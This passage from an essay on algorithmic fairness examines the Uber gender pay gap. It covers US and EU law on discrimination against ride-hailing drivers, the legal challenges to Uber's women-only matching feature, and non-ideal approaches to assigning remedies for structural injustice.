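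Disparate impact law is partly consistent with Young's position. Duke Power had not run the segregated schools, yet it had to stop using a diploma requirement that carried their effects into its employment decisions. The duty is limited, though, since the company only had to drop a rule it didn't need and did not have to improve the schools.

If Uber's drivers were employees, a woman could challenge the rates that rewarded speed and propose a higher rate per minute as a less harmful alternative. She would have trouble supporting her case with statistics. Women's hourly pay was 94 percent of men's, which is above the 80 percent threshold that regulators use for selection rates. That threshold doesn't apply to wages, but it gives a sense of scale. The gap in retention was much larger, with the share of women still driving after six months at 67 percent of the share of men. But the 80 percent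 rule covers an employer's choices, and Uber would say that these women chose to leave.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that investigates workers' complaints, then decided to close its remaining disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

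The order could not repeal the law Congress enacted in 1991, so employees can still sue, but now without the help of the agency's investigators. That help matters more here than in other discrimination cases because a worker needs the company's data to show that a neutral rule harms a group.

The order mainly argues that employers who fear a bad statistic will balance their workforce by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this some support. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. But the argument doesn't apply to every remedy. If Uber had raised its per-minute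 rate for all drivers, it would have treated no driver differently because of gender.

### Why drivers often cannot use these laws

Most ride-hailing drivers can't bring either kind of claim under Title VII, because it protects employees and the companies classify drivers as independent contractors. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of ride-hailing companies that dismiss drivers whose passenger ratings are too low. The companies can evade liability under Title VII even if passengers rate some groups unfairly. *Uber sued by non-white drivers alleging race-biased ratings lead to firings* (Eidelson, 2020) reports that drivers accused Uber of breaking the Civil Rights Act by relying on customers' ratings to fire minority drivers.

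Race is partly an exception because a federal law from 1866 bans intentional racial discrimination in making any contract, including contractors' agreements. No equivalent federal law covers sex discrimination.

State law fills some of the gap. Proposition 22, which California's voters passed in 2020, classified drivers as contractors and so denied them the protection of most workplace discrimination law. But it let them use the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's ban on discrimination by businesses, as Liana Wang explains on the labour-law blog OnLabor.

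A driver with a claim may still not get a hearing in court. HCAMag's *Uber wins arbitration order in driver's race discrimination case* reports that a driver named Vanison sued Uber in September 2025 after it closed his account. Uber's contract required drivers to settle disputes individually in private arbitration unless they opted out by email within 30 days. Vanison, who had no lawyer, argued that these terms were too one-sided to enforce. The judge sent the case to arbitration without ruling on that argument.

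### What the EU's Platform Work Directive requires

In October 2024 the European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive, which sets rules specifically for this kind of work, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Drivers' protection depends partly on how each country writes and enforces that law. Britain has left the EU and has no duty to adopt the directive.

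The directive first covers drivers' employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls its drivers, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

Its rules on algorithms mostly protect contractors as well. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use to assign work and set pay, what data those systems use, and how much weight the main factors carry. Workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and ask a person to review it. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, such as changing the system or no longer using it.

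These rules would have revealed little about the gap in Chicago, where Uber had already published its pay formula. The evaluation every two years could reveal more, but the directive doesn't specify how to measure equal treatment. A company could report the gap between all men and all women, or only the gap that remains after every control, which was negligible in Chicago, and call either figure an evaluation of equal treatment. The directive also doesn't require platforms to publish pay by gender or to close a gap they find.

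Platforms can still check for gender discrimination. They may not use automated systems to infer a worker's race, health, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, but gender isn't on the list. An audit by race would therefore be harder.

Another EU law, the 2023 directive on pay transparency, addresses the pay gap more directly. It makes larger employers report differences in pay between men and women. An employer must review its pay jointly with workers' representatives if the gap among people doing equal work is at least 5 percent and the employer neither justifies it by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor corrects it within six months. Uber's American gap was 5.8 percent of men's pay. The directive covers employees, so drivers would benefit only if they counted as employees. Uber would then argue that speed and experience are objective criteria, which would reopen the dispute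 about which differences to control for.

For personalised pay, the disclosure rules may matter more. Drivers in the Amsterdam collective action are asking a court for some of the same information under data protection law.

### Matching women with women

The legal duties described so far apply to rules that ignore gender. Uber has also tried a remedy that openly uses gender. In July 2025 it announced Women Preferences for the United States, starting with Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. A woman passenger can ask for a woman driver, book one in advance, or set a standing preference, which raises the chance of getting one but does not guarantee it. A woman driver can choose to receive requests only from women.

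Uber first offered the feature in Saudi Arabia in 2019, soon after women there gained the right to drive. In the United States, it added 26 cities in November 2025 and began expanding nationwide on 9 March 2026, according to Axios' *Uber expands women-only ride option nationwide* (2026). It announced the option for Canada in November 2026, according to MobileSyrup's *Uber Canada adds women driver preference, other safety features* (2026).

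Uber's launch announcement, *Coming Soon* (Irving, 2025), gives the aims as "more choice, more confidence, and more flexibility" and mentions that women could use the setting during well-paid evening hours. A later Uber post, *Women Preferences Expands to 26 Cities*, adds the aim of bringing more women onto the platform. Those aims address two of the suspected causes of the pay gap: women avoid places they think are unsafe, and they quit at a high rate.

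One group of male drivers sued Uber and another sued Lyft, which has had a similar programme called Women+ Connect since 2023. Almond and Ruud (2025) argued in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* that Uber's feature gives men fewer and different rides because of their sex. Andre Almond had completed more than 3,300 trips with an average rating of 4.98 stars, and had driven hundreds of women without incident. Almond and Ruud also objected that the feature reinforces a stereotype of men as dangerous.

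It also says that men can now reach only half of the passengers, while women can reach all of them. That is an exaggeration, because most women might not use the setting. Suppose passengers request 1,000 rides, half of them are women, and women drivers make 200 of the trips. If matching ignores gender, women drivers carry about 100 women and 100 men. Now suppose 100 of the women ask for a woman driver and get one. If women drivers still make 200 trips, and the other requests are matched regardless of gender, women drivers carry about 144 women and 56 men. Men still make 800 trips, but carry about 356 women instead of 400.

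So matching directly changes whom men drive, but not necessarily how many trips they make. Men would lose trips if women drivers waited less or worked longer hours and the number of requests stayed the same, but they might lose none if the feature attracted new passengers. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that men lost trips, because the Unruh Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation whether or not anyone lost income. The complaint suggests that the class could exceed 80,000 men, which would put the minimum above $320 million.

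The plaintiffs have a strong precedent. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that car washes and nightclubs could not give women discounts on "Ladies' Day", even if the discounts seemed harmless. Safety is a better reason than a promotion for treating men and women differently, but Wang says the companies would have to show that matching is the "least restrictive" way to make women safer. The male drivers could point to emergency buttons, background checks and trip recordings, which don't sort people by gender. Uber could reply that it already had such measures and still received thousands of complaints of sexual assault.

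Uber had reason to expect a lawsuit whatever it did. The complaint cites testimony from an earlier assault trial that the company had discussed the legal risk of such a feature with its lawyers. It also cites a 2022 internal memo explaining that other countries let companies apply for exemptions from discrimination law. But people suing Uber over assaults have argued that it was negligent not to introduce the feature sooner.

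California law also makes it easier to challenge a remedy than the disadvantage it addresses. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that the Unruh Act covers only intentional discrimination. A woman who earns less under a neutral pay formula therefore has no claim under the Act, but a man can use it to challenge a feature meant to reduce her disadvantage.

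Women's greater need doesn't fully answer the men's complaint. Almond is worse off because of what other men did, which is hard to defend on the liability view. Few people would accept a setting that let passengers ask for white drivers, even if many passengers said it made them comfortable. The best reply is that a preference for white drivers would push a disadvantaged group further out of work, whereas this one may bring in women whom danger keeps out of the trade. But this reply depends on the feature having that effect, and it doesn't show that men should bear the burden. By Young's criteria Uber should bear most of it, since it has more power than its drivers and gains more from extra passengers. It could, for example, pay every driver for unusually long waits in cities where the feature lengthens them.

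No court answered these questions in the drivers' cases. A San Francisco judge sent both to arbitration in May 2026, which left the men unable to seek damages as a group. Daily Journal reported in September that the men had asked to withdraw and the judge had dismissed the suits without prejudice, so they can file again (*Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed*, 2026). Male passengers had filed a separate proposed class action against Uber in April (Kim, *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say*, 2026).

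### Whether matching raises women's pay

Neither Uber nor Lyft has published an estimate of how matching affects women drivers' earnings. The nearest evidence comes from a 2020 report on women-only transport by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. The IFC found that more than half of Uber's women drivers in Brazil drove more once they could choose women passengers. It didn't estimate their pay, and it warned that such services can reduce drivers' incomes.

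American women in the Uber study drove 13 hours a week, so one extra hour at the same rate would raise their weekly earnings by almost 8 percent. Their hourly pay might not rise, because it depends heavily on waiting time. Under Uber's old Chicago formula, a woman who waited one minute less per trip would have earned about $26.30 an hour instead of $25.27, slightly more than the average man. One minute more would have cut her pay to about $24.30. If she accepted only women and half of all requests came from women, her average wait might double, and she would earn about $19.10 an hour. The loss would be smaller if passengers who wanted a woman driver came to her first. Uber told Axios that waits in the pilot cities were "not very different" from usual, but it gave no figures and seems to have meant passengers' waits.

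Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Gender-Related Operational Issues Arising from On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2021), by Tang, Guo and colleagues, models a platform that adds an option for women to ride with women. If women's fear of being matched with men is strong enough, the option benefits the platform and the women who are worried about safety. Men, and women who aren't worried, may be slightly worse off. In the model, the platform can set different wages for male and female drivers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Economics of Women-Driver Ride Hailing*, an earlier version found that the platform would have to pay more to recruit women and couldn't afford to pay men the same, though paying men less would probably be illegal in the United States.

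Matching may also be least effective when passengers need it most. Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who has driven for Uber, told Knowledge at Wharton that passengers are most likely to want a woman driver when leaving a bar on a Saturday night, which is when women are least likely to be driving. Lyft's programme matched women and nonbinary drivers with women and nonbinary passengers 50 percent of the time at the start and 66 percent a year later. The feature changed who rode with whom, but women could still be driving the same hours in the same places for the same money.

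Even if matching removed women's fear entirely, it would have a limited effect on hourly pay. In Cook and colleagues' decomposition for the city of Chicago, crime and bars together accounted for only about 1.2 percentage points of the gap, and some of that reflects high demand near bars. Women who stayed longer would also gain experience, though that takes time.

Uber could already have compared how many women drivers quit in different cities, because the feature reached some cities almost seven months before others. Most women in the earlier data left within six months, so a large effect should be visible. When the nationwide rollout began, Uber told Axios that it had no data to share on whether the pilots had helped recruit women drivers or keep them.

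## What a society-level account of fairness would require

Letting women drivers choose women passengers addresses only one suspected cause of the Uber pay gap. A society-level account of fairness would have to cover the other causes and identify who could do something about each.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain the need for such an account with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and try to close the distance between it and the actual one. Most fairness research does this on a small scale, by choosing some parity between groups as the ideal and adjusting a model until the parity holds. Non-ideal theorists start with a complaint about the actual world, look for its cause, and then work out who should put it right. Anyone who takes this second approach needs seven things:

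1. A unit of analysis wider than one decision. Inequality can build up over many decisions that each look harmless.
2. Data on people's social circumstances. Records of gender and pay contain nothing about childcare or dangerous streets.
3. A causal explanation of the gap, since a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing.
4. A moral standard that separates unjust gaps from acceptable ones.
5. An assignment of tasks to people with the power to carry them out. Without one, each can leave the work to the others.
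6. A voice for the people affected, who know about harms that nobody has recorded.
7. A test that could show the account wrong, because a sensible remedy can still backfire.

None of the main proposals supplies all seven.

### Reforms before and after the decision

In *A broader view of discrimination*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires only people whose names begin with certain letters. The company does little harm, because the people it rejects can apply elsewhere. If every employer adopted the rule, some people could never get a job, yet an audit of any single employer would find nothing new. Employers who train their software on the same data to predict the same outcome can have nearly the same effect.

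People also affect one another's results, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists this among the things fairness research has neglected. If Uber taught beginners where the best-paid trips were, more of them would go there, and experienced drivers would wait longer for trips. A study that followed only the beginners would miss the longer waits.

Green widens the analysis to what happens before and after a decision, in three steps. The first is to ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, or whether the decision makes such a hierarchy worse. If so, the second is to look for reforms. A "relational" reform reduces the difference between groups before the decision, and a "structural" reform reduces how much people lose when the decision goes against them. Green doesn't ask whether an algorithm would help until the third step, and often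 it wouldn't.

For college admissions, a relational reform would share school funding more equally. A structural reform would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that less depended on getting in. For bail, the relational reforms include wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which reduce crime, according to research that Green cites. The structural reforms include supporting high-risk defendants instead of jailing them, and no longer detaining people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Several places had stopped such detention by 2022 and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms have a smaller role in these reforms, such as helping states clear old criminal records.

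Reforms like these would also ease the conflict between fairness criteria. If better schools raised the number of repayers in the second group of loan applicants from 40 to 60, the base rates would be equal and the bank could satisfy all three criteria at once, but the bank doesn't run the schools. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that fairness is still possible despite the impossibility proof, which shows that a decision-maker who controls only its own predictions can't end every disparity alone.

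### Measuring places as well as people

Reducing a difference that arises before the decision requires measuring what produces it. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to collect data on social determinants, which are conditions that people share because they live in the same place or come under the same institution or policy. Social forces must largely explain why the condition varies from place to place. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a zip code doesn't, because it is only a label for an area whose schools a government could improve.

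When researchers average a trait over an area, the definition also requires that the area's boundaries not depend on that trait. The racial mix of a zip code qualifies, but the racial mix of a district on the old redlining maps doesn't, because the mapmakers drew those districts by race.

Census data from California show income differences that race and gender alone can miss. The median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. This is weak evidence that the areas caused the difference, because the index of deprivation itself measures socio-economic disadvantage, and people who earn more can afford to move to less deprived areas.

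Another test by Tang and colleagues is more useful for auditing models. They trained several models to predict income and corrected them for demographic parity by race. In one model, the correction reduced the largest gap between racial groups from 14.8 to 2.5 percentage points. But within the most deprived areas, the corrected model still had a gap of 12.9 points, which was not visible in the overall figure. They report local gaps only for the corrected models, so it is unclear whether the correction reduced the gap in those areas.

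Their medical example uses about 54,000 breast cancer screening records from OSF HealthCare, an American group of hospitals and clinics. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. The records begin in 2012, so some women may have had their first screening before then.

Tang and colleagues then simulated giving 10,000 women in a poor area a first screening. With first screenings at the ages typical of poor areas, 1,367 women were screened by the age at which they developed cancer. With the ages typical of rich areas, 1,461 were, about 7 percent more. The set-up makes this improvement almost automatic, because an earlier first screening is more likely to come before the cancer. The simulation also assumes that the women keep going back. It doesn't show that a new clinic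 or bus route would bring them in sooner, and the researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions from it.

### A paradox about college quotas

In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled out racial quotas in college admissions. Tang and colleagues prove that such a quota is more likely to create a new unfairness when regions are more equal.

Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority students apply for 100 places, and the college reserves 30 places for minority students, ten more than would match their share of applicants. In the model, the college admits 15 percent of minority applicants and 8.75 percent of majority applicants from each region. Students in the rich region are better prepared, whatever their race.

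A minority applicant in the rich region needs a score that 15 percent of students there reach. If only 5 percent of students in the poor region reach that score, a majority applicant there can get in with a lower one. But if the poor region's schools improve and 12 percent reach it, the majority applicant there needs a higher score than the minority applicant in the rich region.

The paradox depends on the proof's assumption that the college admits the same share of each group from both regions. An ordinary quota instead sets one minimum score for each group. Under the model's other assumptions, majority applicants then always need a higher score than minority applicants, however unequal the regions are. So the paradox disappears, but the worry behind it gets stronger, because an ordinary quota never helps majority students from bad schools. A plan like the one in Texas, which guarantees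 university places to the top students at each high school, helps poor regions regardless of race.

Data on places would explain less about a gap between men and women, because a street has the same crime rate for everyone who lives on it. Uber would also need to know how the same conditions affect men and women differently, such as who has to be home when school ends.

Such data can also do harm. A lender could use neighbourhood deprivation as a legal stand-in for race, and someone could identify individuals from detailed local records. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend using social determinants to audit models, but generally not to decide individual cases. They also want auditors to redraw the boundaries and check that the results still hold.

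### Using fairness criteria to find causes

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan advise organisations to treat statistical fairness criteria as diagnostics rather than constraints, at least at first. For example, a bank whose approval rates differ between groups, violating demographic parity, would try to find out what is wrong instead of simply changing its thresholds until the rates match.

Fazelpour and Lipton describe how the constraint can disadvantage some women. Researchers tested an algorithm on admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to select men and women at equal rates without using gender, so it favoured applicants in subfields popular with women, such as human–computer interaction. Women who applied in machine learning, where the programme most needed them, were worse off than before.

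Most fairness algorithms do what *A broader view of discrimination* calls reallocation, meaning that they give some of the available places or loans to a different group. This is one of seven types of change that the chapter describes for organisations, and the only one that needs no idea of why the gap arose. The evidence for the others varies:

- Training staff out of their prejudices is popular, but field experiments give it little support.
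- Replacing judgment with rules can work well. When mortgage lenders lost their discretion, approvals of minority and low-income applicants rose by nearly 30 percent and predictions of default improved. But rules can also move the bias to an earlier stage, as when a recruiter's ranking of colleges leaves out historically Black ones.
- Procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals, let people correct mistakes. Few employers offer them to people they reject.
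- Outreach can be cheap. The University of Michigan sent flyers about a scholarship to high-achieving students from low-income families, who became more than twice as likely to apply and to enrol. A control group could get the same scholarship but hadn't received the flyer.
- An organisation can act on causes, for example by offering job training, or change its own environment, for example by dealing with a hostile workplace.

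Some changes need more than one organisation. A justice system that aimed to rehabilitate people instead of locking them up would have less use for risk scores. Communities can demand the right to refuse a technology, and campaigners have won local bans on facial recognition this way. Laws and technology workers' unions can also limit what companies build.

### Deciding which gaps are unjust

Demographic parity treats all gaps between groups alike. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education, one between East Asian and white students and one between Black and white students. Both violate parity, but East Asian students are ahead despite a history of discrimination, while Black students are behind because of one. Decisions can also satisfy parity and still be unjust, as when a judge wrongs many prisoners by refusing parole to everyone.

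Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a more specific standard: whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant injustice. Footage of a robbery would still be informative, but records of past crime by neighbourhood mostly wouldn't, because segregation and lack of investment concentrated crime in particular neighbourhoods. They conclude that the police should be more cautious about acting on the crime records than on the footage. They object that Hellman's argument about compounding injustice can't distinguish the two, since either kind of evidence sends more police to neighbourhoods that have already suffered injustice.

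Uber would meet this standard, because even in a just society faster drivers would complete more trips and experienced drivers would know better where to go. But Loi and colleagues designed their test for evidence, and it doesn't cover whether women had a fair chance to gain experience.

A standard for Uber could instead compare the options open to men and women. The pay gap looks acceptable if women could have earned the extra money at about the same risk and burden as men, but unjust if they would have faced more danger. People would still disagree about which burdens count. Whether they include childcare, for example, would depend on whether they see raising children as a private choice or as work that society depends on.

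### Who acts and who has a say

The people who notice a problem often can't fix it. In the college warning systems that McConvey and colleagues describe, the college is responsible for a vendor's model it can't inspect, and advisers work through lists they didn't help make. Any assignment of tasks has to reflect what each party is able to do. An adviser can't change the model, but a college could demand access to it when it next negotiates the contract.

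Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in judging whether a hierarchy exists, because they usually recognise one more readily than privileged groups do. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that taking part in a design process is work, which organisations should pay for, and that a company can use consultation to look responsive while changing nothing. Uber would have to contact former drivers as well as current ones, because the women who could best explain why women quit no longer drive for it.

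### The account applied to Uber

The table applies these requirements to attrition and to the three factors that explain the hourly gap. The causes it lists are the most likely on current evidence, but they are not established.

| | Level of the likely cause | Who could act | What they could do | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Interpersonal (harassment); structural (demands on women's time) | Uber; governments | Make harassment easier to report and respond more firmly; fund evening childcare | The share of women still driving after six months rises relative to men's |
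| Speed | Structural (norms about risk); organizational (rates that reward speed) | Uber | Warn drivers who speed or run a high risk of crashing; pay more per minute and less per mile | Crashes per mile fall, and faster drivers gain less per hour |
| Location | Structural (unsafe streets, unequal neighbourhoods); interpersonal (passengers' conduct) | City governments; Uber | Make streets safer; act on reports from particular districts | Women make a larger share of trips near bars, with no rise in incidents per trip |
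| Experience | Organizational (drivers learn alone, and bonuses favour frequent drivers); structural (women have fewer hours to drive) | Uber; drivers' groups | Teach all new drivers which places and requests pay best; redesign bonuses | Beginners' hourly pay moves closer to that of experienced drivers |

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest better reporting, speed warnings, lessons for new drivers and safer streets. None of these measures requires agreement on whether women drivers face discrimination. An economist who attributes the gap to preferences can still support speed warnings because they prevent crashes. Agreement on evening childcare will be harder. It costs far more, and taxpayers may ask whether they are correcting an injustice or subsidising a choice.

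Some remedies could achieve more than others. Real learning from experience accounts for roughly 0.9 points of Chicago's 3.6-point gap, so lessons that halved beginners' disadvantage would close about an eighth of the gap, or less if the best districts then became crowded.

Each row needs its own measurement because an improvement in one can make another look worse. Low-earning drivers seem more likely to quit, so if Uber persuaded more women to stay, many of those women would be low earners. Women's average hourly pay could then fall even though more women were earning money from driving.

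Measurement also helps avoid remedies that backfire. Many universities give new parents of either sex extra time before their tenure decision. According to a study cited in *A broader view of discrimination*, these policies raised men's tenure rates and lowered women's, presumably because men got more research done in the extra time.

Fazelpour and Lipton would treat any ideal of fairness as a hypothesis, which people should revise if acting on it doesn't resolve the complaint. Uber would therefore need to state in advance what result would count against the account. If firmer action reduced harassment but women still quit at the same rate, harassment was probably not the main reason they left, and Uber should look at pay and childcare instead.

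### Three objections

The account may be too broad to guide anyone. Green's reforms for bail alone range from housing policy to criminal records, and Green accepts that the method provides no precise roadmap. The reply is that each reform can go ahead without the others, and that reformers can narrow the list in stages, a method borrowed from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. They list the changes they would like, then drop those that wouldn't work in practice, then those that can't win enough support. This shortens the list but doesn't rank what is left, so a city or company choosing between speed warnings and childcare would also need estimates of what each costs and how much of the gap it would close.

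A second objection is that the account makes engineers settle political questions. Voters disagree about whether a difference between groups reflects a hierarchy, and programmers have no special authority to decide. But engineers already make political choices without calling them that. When they build software that decides where to send police patrols, they have to put some aim first, such as preventing crime or improving the life of a neighbourhood, and people disagree about which matters more. Green would let the public decide which policies to reform and whether to use an algorithm at all. That works better for courts than for Uber, whose drivers and passengers don't vote on how it is run. Giving disadvantaged groups extra weight in deciding whether a hierarchy exists also isn't neutral, since people who doubt that one exists will think this assumes the answer.

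Tang and colleagues hold that an audit of structural injustice must come before any attempt to mitigate it, and the most practical worry about this requirement is delay. If a full history had to come first, hospitals would have kept using an algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness while researchers studied why Black patients received less care. A company could also cite society's complexity as a reason to do nothing.

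Tang and colleagues could answer that their audit is much shorter than a history. It has eight steps, such as reporting a model's errors separately for rich and poor areas, and an organisation could do most of them with data it already has. Some repairs need even less investigation. Uber could have ended its lower fee for early joiners without knowing why women tended to join later, because the fee had little justification and the change would have been easy to reverse. A racial quota or a separate threshold needs more investigation because it takes places or loans from some people to give them to others.
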